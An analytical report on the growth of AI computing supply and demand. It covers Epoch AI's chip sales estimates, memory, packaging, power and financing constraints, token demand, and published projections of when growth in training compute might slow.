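In January 2026 Epoch AI had published a higher growth rate, 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. It came from fitting a single exponential trend to quarterly sales over the whole period, which included the surge of 2023. A simple average shows how much the window matters. One year of 6x growth followed by two years of 2.5x growth gives:

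(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) = 3.35x a year

Most of the drop in growth from 3.3x to 2.5x had happened by the start of 2024. Anyone who compared the two published rates without noticing their dates could conclude that the drop happened during 2026.

The longer window is also weaker because Epoch AI's data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, so the total jumps when these companies enter. Epoch AI considered the effect minimal because they made less than 10% of all chips at the time, but in the January table they account for about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. The later cut to Trainium2 would reduce that share, but some of the growth in the older estimate probably came from counting more companies. A trend that starts in 2024 avoids this problem.

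The choice of 2023 as a baseline is also debatable. The table shows Nvidia's sales at six-month intervals, added up from Epoch AI's January figures for each chip.

| Quarter | Nvidia sales (H100-equivalents) | Change over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71,000 | |
| Q4 2022 | 77,000 | +8% |
| Q2 2023 | 212,000 | +175% |
| Q4 2023 | 450,000 | +112% |
| Q2 2024 | 682,000 | +52% |

Sales were almost flat in the second half of 2022, when Nvidia was winding down its older A100 and had only begun to ship the H100. A year later, they were nearly six times as high. The flat period was a lull between chip generations rather than the end of growth. But the recovery owed as much to ChatGPT, released in November 2022, as to the H100, so 2023 looks unusual in combining a new product with a sudden rise in demand.

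The possible slowdown since 2024 is harder to judge. Epoch AI had only about ten quarterly figures for the period, and its 90% intervals for a single chip in a single quarter typically span a factor of two. If growth fell from 2.5x to 2x a year, quarterly sales would end the first year just 20% lower than on the old path. A test on so few uncertain figures could easily miss a change that small, so the lack of a statistically significant slowdown is weak evidence that growth has held steady.

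### What Rubin sales would settle

Performance per dollar rises in spurts, as it did when buyers moved to Blackwell. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, had brought in no recorded revenue by the end of the July quarter, the latest available when Epoch AI made its October estimate. In the following quarter, which ended on 25 October, Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for that quarter, up 110% from a year earlier, so Rubin's share was about 19%.

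That is too small to test the lull explanation. If Rubin takes a share s of spending and gives k times as much computing power per dollar as Blackwell, the effect on quarterly additions is:

additions at the same spending = 1 + s × (k − 1)

If k is 2, additions rise by 19% at a 19% share, about the same as the difference between the two growth rates above. At a 70% share they rise by 70%, which would be easy to detect. Blackwell went from about a third of Nvidia's data centre revenue to nearly 70% of its computing revenue in a single quarter in early 2025. If Rubin follows a similar path, growth should pick up in the first half of 2027. If growth keeps falling while Rubin makes up most sales, the slowdown must have another cause.

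Epoch AI will also need a good estimate of Rubin's price, since revenue can grow because Nvidia sells more chips or because it charges more for each one. Nvidia's revenue grew 110%. If a dollar bought the same computing power as a year earlier, the computing power sold grew 2.1x, but if it bought 49% more, in line with the recent average, the computing power sold grew 3.1x. Both figures are approximate because part of the revenue came from networking equipment.

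### Memory

A finished AI chip combines three things that come from different production lines. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that hold a model's numbers and deliver them quickly. Advanced packaging joins the logic and the memory on a common base. The scarcest of the three sets the limit:

finished chips = min(L/l, M/m, P/p)

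Here L, M and P are the supplies of logic, memory and packaging, and l, m and p are the amounts that one chip needs. If there is enough logic for 2 million chips, packaging for 1.2 million and memory for 1 million, manufacturers can make 1 million chips, and doubling the output of logic would not increase that number.

Memory and packaging were the scarce components in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Researchers reach such results by multiplying the estimated production of each chip by the components it needs, allowing for faulty parts, and comparing the total with world supply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for components also allows for the delay between using a part and selling the finished chip. Without that correction, chips sold during a shortage would seem to have used components that manufacturers had not yet made.

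Newer chips use more memory for the same amount of calculation. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, while a B300 has about 288 gigabytes, 3.6 times as much, but does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations. A B300 therefore has 114 gigabytes for each H100-equivalent of computing power, 42% more than an H100. If chip makers continue this trend, memory output has to grow faster than computing power.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM. They also make ordinary memory for phones, laptops and servers, which competes with HBM for space in the same factories. Micron has said that a gigabyte of a recent type of HBM takes about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Total output in gigabytes therefore falls when factories switch to HBM. Contract prices for ordinary memory rose by well over half in the first quarter of 2026.

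Such price increases hurt AI companies less than most buyers. HBM has typically cost $10 to $20 a gigabyte, so the memory in a B300 costs around $4,300, about a tenth of the chip's price. If the memory's cost doubled and Nvidia passed on only the increase, the chip would become 10% more expensive. To keep its gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia would have to raise the price by about $17,000, or 40%. Customers short of computing power might pay even the larger increase. A phone maker with a thin margin may have to sell fewer phones or put less memory in each.

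The shortage therefore limits AI mainly through the amount of memory available, and AI chip makers have been getting more of it. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped (how fast their memory can deliver data) grows 4.0x to 4.5x a year over the long run. Bandwidth grows faster than capacity because each new type of HBM is also faster, but growth this fast would hardly be possible without a large rise in memory output.

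Easing the shortage depends on new factories, which need time to reach full output after they are built. SK Hynix started building its first factory at Yongin, South Korea, in early 2025 and planned to finish it in 2027. A reasonable estimate is that a new factory adds substantial supply two to three years after construction starts. The shortage became severe in late 2025, so factories begun in response would have their main effect from about 2028.

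SK Hynix has forecast that the shortage will last until 2030. Its executives know their own building plans better than outsiders do, but the company also benefits when customers expect scarcity and sign long contracts. Companies have time to build new factories before 2030, so the forecast assumes that demand will keep exceeding supply even if they decide to add more capacity. The polysilicon shortage of the 2000s ended in a glut once new plants opened.

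Memory makers are less affected by the lack of firm orders that had held back silicon producers. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributed most of the latest increase to multiyear memory contracts. It expects to take delivery of $69 billion by the end of January 2027 and $203 billion the following year, which leaves $118 billion for later years.

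These orders give memory makers a reason to expand, and Nvidia will still owe the money if demand for AI chips falls. The orders also reserve much of the coming output for Nvidia, so its rivals could stay short of memory after the general shortage has eased.

### Packaging

Most leading AI chips depend on CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), a packaging process developed by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's logic dies. The process places the dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of silicon. Thousands of fine connections in the silicon carry data between them, packed more densely than an ordinary circuit board allows. A shortage of CoWoS capacity therefore delays chips even when their logic dies and memory are ready.

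The capacity needed per chip also grows. Larger chips with more memory stacks take up more of the silicon layer, so fewer fit on a wafer. TSMC could process 50% more wafers and still deliver fewer than 50% more chips, although each would be more powerful.

Packaging lines are generally quicker to add than memory factories, because they use less demanding equipment and can go into existing buildings. TSMC worked to double its CoWoS capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, but packaging was still one of the two main constraints in 2025 because demand had grown at least as fast as capacity.

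Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, has said that the constraint on AI's expansion changes almost every year. According to LongPort, he said it was packaging a few years ago, then power, then data centres, and that it was now returning to chip manufacturing. Patel was describing the whole expansion, including the buildings where chips run, while Epoch AI's finding for 2025 covers only what limited chip production. Both accounts can be true, because a company can be short of packaging and electricity in the same year.

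### Power, construction and money

Electricity limits how many of the finished chips can run. A B300 draws up to 1,400 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. One gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can therefore run around 360,000 B300s, which have the computing power of 900,000 H100s. It could run about 710,000 actual H100s. Newer chips use less power per calculation, but the savings are far too small to support 2.5x growth a year without many new sites.

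At this stage, a developer may wait years for a grid connection if the local utility has to build new lines or substations. Some install their own gas turbines instead, but manufacturers of large turbines also have long backlogs. Residents concerned about noise, water use and electricity bills have also blocked or delayed American projects worth tens of billions of dollars since 2024. A company that loses one site can often install its chips at another, so the value of these projects overstates the computing power lost.

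The largest sites have grown quickly despite these obstacles. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Meta's Prometheus held it in May 2026 with about 760,000. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July. In November, Colossus 2 was still the largest site in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

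Colossus 2's record may now stand for more than a year. In Epoch AI's June projections, the next site to beat it is Google's Goodnight, with 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027. On the seven-month trend, the record would have reached 4.9 million by then. Meta's Hyperion is projected to come closer to the trend in relative terms, with 3.7 million in January 2028 compared with 6.5 million on trend.

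Many sites below the record are due to grow during the 15 months when a chart of the record would be flat and look like a pause. The table gives four of them, with Epoch AI's estimates and projections from June.

| Site | May 2026 | Later projection |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 1.0 million (October 2026) |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 510,000 | 1.0 million (November 2026) |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 450,000 | 890,000 (February 2027) |
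| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0 | 990,000 (November 2026) |
| Total | 1.7 million | 3.9 million |

Together the four would more than double in nine months without any of them breaking the record. The flat stretch would matter to a developer who wanted to run one enormous training job at one site, but much less to anyone who can divide the work between sites. The projections depend on construction plans, which can slip, and they leave out sites that nobody has yet announced or discovered.

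Money could also become a limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies as a group would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding at this pace.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI hardware. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, described a partnership with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion went towards 1 gigawatt for Anthropic. At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion.

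A financial limit could come with less warning than a shortage of memory or power, because lenders can change their minds within weeks, whereas observers can follow the schedules for new factories and grid connections for years. Chips already on order would still arrive for a while, so the change would appear in orders and loan terms well before it affected installed compute.

### Growth in TPUs and laboratory spending

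Figures from the autumn of 2026 show no general halt in supply. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters, to roughly 800,000 chips, according to Epoch AI. The total computing power of these shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the average chip also became about 20% more powerful. The doubling partly reflects a new model reaching mass production, so it would be a mistake to assume the same growth rate for a full year. Broadcom expected its AI chip revenue to rise further, to $21.7 billion in the following quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

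TPUs also need HBM and advanced packaging, so part of this increase may have come at the expense of other chips rather than adding to world supply. But total supply has kept growing. In November, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of AI chips had grown 2.6x in a year.

The same analysis found much faster growth, 4.6x, in the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. Agents must keep a lot of earlier text available while they work, so they depend heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. Recent chips have improved more in these respects than in raw calculation. H100-equivalents measure only calculation, so growth in that unit can slow while what the hardware can do for customers grows faster.

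AI laboratories' spending on computing is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing about 4x a year, and OpenAI's about 3x. In a shortage, though, some of the extra money pays for higher rents on the same chips. If a laboratory's spending triples while rents rise by half, it gets only twice as much computing.

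### Demand for tokens

Companies complain of a shortage of computing power even though its supply more than doubles every year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, is growing about 10x a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing about 3.4x.

The supply estimate starts with one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, a Blackwell model, running Kimi K2.6, a large model that anyone can download. The rack first reads a request and then writes the answer one token at a time. Reading mostly takes calculation. Writing mostly takes memory bandwidth, because the chips must fetch the model's numbers again for every token. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the simplest version of Epoch AI's model gives the time for a batch of B requests as:

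time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

The first term is the time for calculation and the second is the time for moving data. The two can happen at once, so the larger term sets the total time. With few requests, the rack spends most of its time fetching the model, so it can serve more users without taking much longer. The terms are equal at about 869 requests. Beyond that, larger batches don't increase the rack's output, which is at most 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second.

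Real racks fall short of this. After refining the model and comparing it with 111 test runs, Epoch AI settled on an estimate of about 400,000 tokens a second per rack. Nvidia had sold about 27,000 such racks by the end of 2025, which gives a total of nearly 11 billion tokens a second. Racks with the newer GB300 bring the total to 20 billion. That total falls to 6 billion when requests have 25,000 tokens of input, and to 500 million when they have 128,000. AI agents often work with inputs this long.

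Epoch AI based its growth estimate on the trends in computing power (3.4x a year) and memory bandwidth (4.1x a year). In the long run, the slower of the two limits growth.

Demand is much harder to measure. Epoch AI noted that the number of tokens processed had grown about 10x a year, both at Google and in an outside estimate for all providers. It also estimated the level of demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as many tokens as staff at Meta and Apple reportedly use or are allowed. That would require between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

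The ratio of demand to supply would then grow by 10 ÷ 3.4, or about 2.9x, a year. The date of a shortage depends on where the two start. If all the estimates applied to the same day, demand would overtake supply after:

| Input per request | Supply (tokens a second) | Low demand (200 million) | High demand (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
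| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | already exceeded |

The estimate ranges from "already exceeded" to more than four years, so it is a poor guide to timing. It also covers only Nvidia's two main Blackwell systems, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and assumes that none of them are used to train models.

The two growth rates are not strictly comparable either, because Google's 10x figure measures tokens that its computers actually produced. Production cannot outgrow capacity for long, so Google must have had spare chips, used smaller models or made its software more efficient. Any of these could postpone a shortage for a while. The later finding that capacity for agents grew 4.6x in a year would also reduce the growth of the gap to about 2.2x.

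Some users' demand is growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. That rate can't last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, but even a few months of it takes a noticeable number of chips.

Chips can run short even while supply keeps growing. Suppose supply and demand are both 100 units today. After a year at Epoch AI's growth rates, customers would want 1,000 units at the same price and suppliers could provide 340. About two thirds of demand would go unmet, although output had more than tripled. Prices would rise, or providers would limit use and move customers to smaller models. Solar panel factories were in a similar position before 2008, when output grew every year but silicon was still scarce.

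The important number for installed compute in this example is 340. The shortage affects who gets that compute and how developers divide it between research and paying customers.

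## Projections of when compute growth will slow

The compute used to train the largest AI models grew about 4x a year in the early 2020s. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If both rates continued, a few developers would eventually need every new chip in the world, so growth in training compute has to slow at some point. Researchers have been predicting a slowdown since at least 2020, but they have given different dates and causes.

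### Predictions from 2020 and 2022

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI reported that the compute behind the largest training runs had been growing about 11.5x a year since 2012. Bergal, in *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, a 2020 talk, considered how long money could sustain that rate. The largest experiment of 2018 had cost about $10 million. If spending alone had to pay for four more years of growth, the largest experiment of 2022 would cost:

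$10 million × 11.5⁴ = $175 billion

That is close to 1% of American GDP, which Bergal took as the amount a very interested government might spend. Further growth would then depend mostly on cheaper chips, and even her generous estimate was a 3x improvement a year. She concluded that compute growth would probably slow, but she was not sure that AI progress would slow much as a result, because better algorithms might compensate.

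CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in *AI and Compute* (2022) that compute growth "cannot be sustained for long" and might already be slowing. It cited the expense of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and the communication bottlenecks between processors that very large models create. CSET expected researchers to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and advised governments to invest in talent instead of simply outspending their rivals on computing power.

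Both were right that compute growth of 11.5x a year could not last. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2e25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros). *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) estimates that the largest models of 2024 used about 3e26 FLOP, so compute grew 3.9x a year. At 11.5x a year, the 2024 models would have used nine times as much. But 11.5x was an unusually high starting point. CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model of 2012, which works out at 5.3x a year. Growth has slowed only a little from that average.

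The turn away from scale that CSET expected did not happen. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4% of American GDP early that year. The industry as a whole has therefore passed Bergal's 1%, but that figure was for a single experiment, and no experiment has come near it.

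### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in 2024, estimated the largest training run possible given limits on electricity, chip production, training data and latency (the delay when calculations have to wait for one another). If training compute kept growing 4x a year, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2e29 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's training did.

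To find the electricity this would take, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that used 4e25 FLOP on a cluster drawing 27 megawatts. A 2e29 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4x as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that, and training runs to last 3x as long:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) = 5,600 MW, or about 6 gigawatts

It then estimated the power supply. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts, which would reach 90 by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Other uses, such as web services, would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and devote 80% of its share, or 8 gigawatts, to one training run across many sites. The amount left for AI is very sensitive to the growth rate because it is the difference between two larger numbers. It would be 12 gigawatts if total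 capacity grew 10% a year and 61 if it grew 20%.

Epoch AI assumed that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would let chip production grow by 30% to 100% a year, and that new chips would get 44% faster each year. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could obtain a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would need to be about 100 million.

The data limit follows from a common formula for training compute:

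C = 6 × N × D

Under the Chinchilla rule, from a DeepMind experiment, a developer gets the most from its compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Training compute in FLOP is then C = 0.3 × D², where D is the number of tokens in the training data. The web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a run of about 8e28 FLOP, which is less than half of what the trend requires. Epoch AI therefore included images and video, which raised the estimate but made it far less certain, because nobody knows how much text a second of video is worth. It left out synthetic data, which is generated by AI models, although it thought such data might remove the limit but require more compute.

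Latency sets a minimum length for a training run. A model works through its layers in order and updates its parameters after each batch of data, so the run must last at least the number of batches times the number of layers times the delay per layer. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but beyond a certain batch size, each update improves the model only slightly more.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
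|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible, so compute growth could stay on trend until 2030. It expected power to limit growth first, followed by chips. For power, time was a bigger obstacle than money, because paying for all the power they needed would cost developers only about 40% as much as the chips, while a long-distance transmission line takes about ten years to complete.

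### The 2030 estimate compared with 2025 and 2026

Chip supply has grown about as Epoch AI expected. Its assumptions about production and chip speed together imply that the total computing power of new chips would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year, and the measured rate since 2024 is 2.5x. Packaging and memory were the scarce components in 2025, as Epoch AI had predicted.

The estimate that the best-supplied American developer would have about 10 gigawatts of power in 2030 now looks too cautious. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, as Epoch AI reported in May 2026. Some outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Construction can fall behind such plans, but OpenAI could be two years late and still reach 10 gigawatts before 2030.

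Epoch AI left open whether companies would pay for growth on this scale. It suggested that investors might be convinced if a model such as GPT-5 brought in over $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by February 2026 the company's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $25 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, up from about $16 billion in 2025.

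The assumption that one run can take 80% of a developer's compute has less support. In 2024, final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because a company could put most of its chips into one run for a few months. But if the share were 20%, the largest run would be a quarter as large, and with compute growing 4x a year, it would reach 2e29 FLOP a year later. Outsiders also know little about the size of recent runs, because developers of closed models have published few details since early 2025.

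Data could be a tighter limit than the Chinchilla rule implies. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Sparse models learn more from the same compute but need more data. Nesov suggests that a model using 1 in 32 of its parameters for each token might need 240 training tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, 500 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of only 6e27 FLOP, about a twelfth of the earlier figure. Developers can make up some of the difference by reusing data. In the experiments Nesov cites, training on the same text five times worked nearly as well as training on five times as much text, and some benefit remained up to about 15 repetitions.

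### Lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued for Epoch AI in 2025 that a slowdown could begin well before any of these limits if each expansion takes longer than the last. Investors don't know how much money a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they are unlikely to pay for it all at once. They are more likely to fund one stage, wait until the resulting products are on sale, and then decide on the next. Each stage also requires bigger kinds of construction that take longer to finish.

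| Investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

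From the first row to the last, investment rises 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years, so each tenfold increase adds about a year. Edelman and Ho applied this to OpenAI, which had roughly $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a single delay of 1.8 years would move the date to about 2032. They estimated 2035 because the delays accumulate as the company grows. Growth would then average only about 1.5x a year over the decade.

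Edelman and Ho were less sure about the size of the effect than about its direction, and thought it plausible that each tenfold increase would add only four months. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Developers can also apply for permits before they have funding, or put up several buildings at once.

There was little sign of the slowdown by late 2026. OpenAI's planned spending on compute for the year was three times the 2025 figure, faster than the 2.2x growth that Edelman and Ho had taken as the trend before any delay. They had expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that it would be operating on a large scale by January 2028. Microsoft did cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by about 3%, from $175 billion to $170 billion, because, as Fitzgerald notes, other companies were late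 in delivering capacity.

Part of the explanation is that developers can take over compute that already exists. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It may pay up to $15 billion a year, but Colossus 1 was already built, so Anthropic did not have to wait for its construction. The lead-time argument will be stronger when developers have fewer existing chips to rent.

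### The useful length of a training run

Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a rival that starts later, with better chips and methods, can finish at the same time with a better model.

The best length can be calculated if progress is smooth. Suppose that chips and methods together improve by a factor of g a year, and that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it trains for L years, the effective compute is proportional to:

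L × g^(−L)

A longer training run allows more computation, but it has to start earlier, with worse technology. The best length in years is L = 1 / ln(g), where g is the factor by which algorithms and hardware together improve each year. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved 6x a year, the best length would be under six months.

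If training runs keep lengthening at the rate they have since 2020, they would reach this length in about May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training compute grows 4x a year until then, with longer runs contributing a factor of 1.4, its growth would slow to 2.9x a year once runs stop lengthening. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips for each run, including chips delivered while training is under way.

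This result also weakens part of Epoch AI's own 2030 estimate. Epoch AI had assumed a training run of more than 300 days for a 2e29 FLOP model at a single 5-gigawatt site, which is longer than the most useful length.

### Cash flow and borrowing

Large technology companies have paid for most of the expansion with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate. Epoch AI projected that capital spending at the five companies it tracked would exceed this cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would make their free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) negative. Epoch AI assumed that capital spending would keep growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%.

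The crossover came slightly early, with Advisor Perspectives (2026) reporting that combined spending already exceeded operating cash flow in the second quarter. Epoch AI's trend lines had put Alphabet's crossover in early 2027, but *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (Cai and Sriram, 2026) reports that the company had negative free cash flow of $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $9.1 billion in the third. The second quarter was Alphabet's first with negative free cash flow in 22 years as a public company. In October, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Meta's free cash flow had also turned negative, about a year ahead of the trend. Microsoft still had positive free cash flow.

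The four companies in Fitzgerald's count still spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier, above the 70% trend. Alphabet told investors that its capital spending would rise significantly again in 2027. Its shares fell about 10% after the announcement, though it had also earned less from advertising than analysts expected. Jeremy Saltsburg, an investment officer at Check Capital, said a $300 billion budget could scare the market.

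Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder. Younger companies are borrowing too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic had annualised revenue of less than $9 billion when it announced the plan. About $35 billion of the debt is for the Broadcom deal for TPUs, which a separate company will own and rent to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover most of the lenders' losses. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt with this protection but wanted 8.5% on $4.5 billion without it, partly because that portion will also be repaid last.

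Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The evidence shows that lenders will fund a company as young as Anthropic at this scale, but most were relying on Broadcom's credit. Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion on chips that use a little over 1 gigawatt. On the same terms, the 20 gigawatts that Broadcom hopes to help finance by 2028 would require more than $500 billion of guarantees. A fall in demand for AI would hurt both Anthropic and Broadcom, so the guarantee would be weakest when lenders needed it most. The Information has described capital as the primary bottleneck, citing an estimate from Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion.

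If borrowing stopped and capital spending could rise only as fast as operating cash flow, or 23% a year, the computing power added annually would still grow about 1.7x a year, compared with 2.3x if spending kept rising by 70%. Both figures assume that chips provide 35% more computing power per dollar each year.

### If spending stops growing

Nesov's projection covers a later stage, when spending can no longer rise. It tracks the cost of the largest system used to train a single model.

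| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 7.2e18 | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1e20 | $4 to $5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1e21 | $22 to $28 billion |
| 2028 | Projected | 1.5e22 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projected | | $770 billion |

The computing power of these systems grows about 3.55x a year, but performance per dollar improves only 1.4x, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Nesov considered $140 billion in 2028 borderline plausible and $770 billion in 2030 probably impossible unless AI had become far more capable by then. If spending levelled off after 2028, growth would fall to 1.4x a year. The systems of 2022 to 2028 would have become about 2,000 times as powerful in six years, and repeating that increase would take:

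ln(2,000) ÷ ln(1.4) = 22.6 years

That would be in about 2050. This calculation is one reason some people expect very capable AI to arrive either soon or much later.

Readers of the essay questioned the 1.4x growth rate. One estimated that chip production would keep growing 1.3x a year and chip performance 1.2x, or 1.56x combined, which would bring the date forward to about 2045. The reader also pointed out that Nvidia might have to accept lower profit margins if spending stopped growing. Nesov replied that this could happen only once and would save less than three years.

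Revenue in 2026 makes the 2028 system look more affordable than it did when Nesov wrote. Spread over four years of use, its $140 billion cost comes to $35 billion a year before electricity and interest. OpenAI planned to spend more than that on compute in 2026, although much of its compute serves customers. On the same basis, the 2030 system would cost over $190 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $47 billion in May 2026. At 40% annual growth, it would reach about $180 billion by mid-2030, too little to pay for the 2030 system, but if it doubled every year, it would reach $750 billion.

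Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argued that revenue growth would slow. He estimated that work that can be done remotely pays about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and assumed that AI could automate all of this work once revenue reached that level. Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years if it kept growing exponentially. But since early 2023 its growth had looked closer to linear, with about $20 billion of annualised revenue added each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil favoured a path between the two, with the growth rate dropping by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His median estimate for full automation of remote work was about 20 years. He compared AI with internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

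Nvidia's data centre revenue did not keep growing in a straight line. It more than doubled in the year to October 2026, adding an average of $56 billion of annualised revenue each quarter. Much of this money comes from companies that are borrowing to buy chips, so it is weaker evidence of how much users pay for AI.

Anthropic's revenue is a better test. Erdil had observed that AI companies earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT, so revenue grew only as fast as the supply of chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in the first five months of 2026. If the full-year compute forecasts were even roughly right, its compute cannot have grown fivefold in that time, so it must have been earning much more per chip. However, this is only a few months of evidence from one company, for a forecast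 that covers decades.

Revenue growth can also appear to slow shortly before it accelerates. In February 2026, Epoch AI suggested that Anthropic's growth might have begun to slow, since it had dropped from 10x to 7x a year since the previous July. The company's revenue then more than tripled in one quarter.

### What each mechanism would produce

The proposed causes of a slowdown would have different effects on compute.

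| Mechanism | Possible timing | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for power connections or factories | Already delaying some projects | Temporary pause, until construction is finished |
| Lenders or shareholders lose confidence | Any time | Temporary pause, perhaps a sudden one |
| Lead times increase with scale | As spare capacity runs out | Gradual slowdown |
| Training runs reach their useful length | About 2027 | One-time drop in the growth rate of training compute |
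| Developers run out of others' compute to take over | Late 2020s | Slowdown to the growth rate of world supply |
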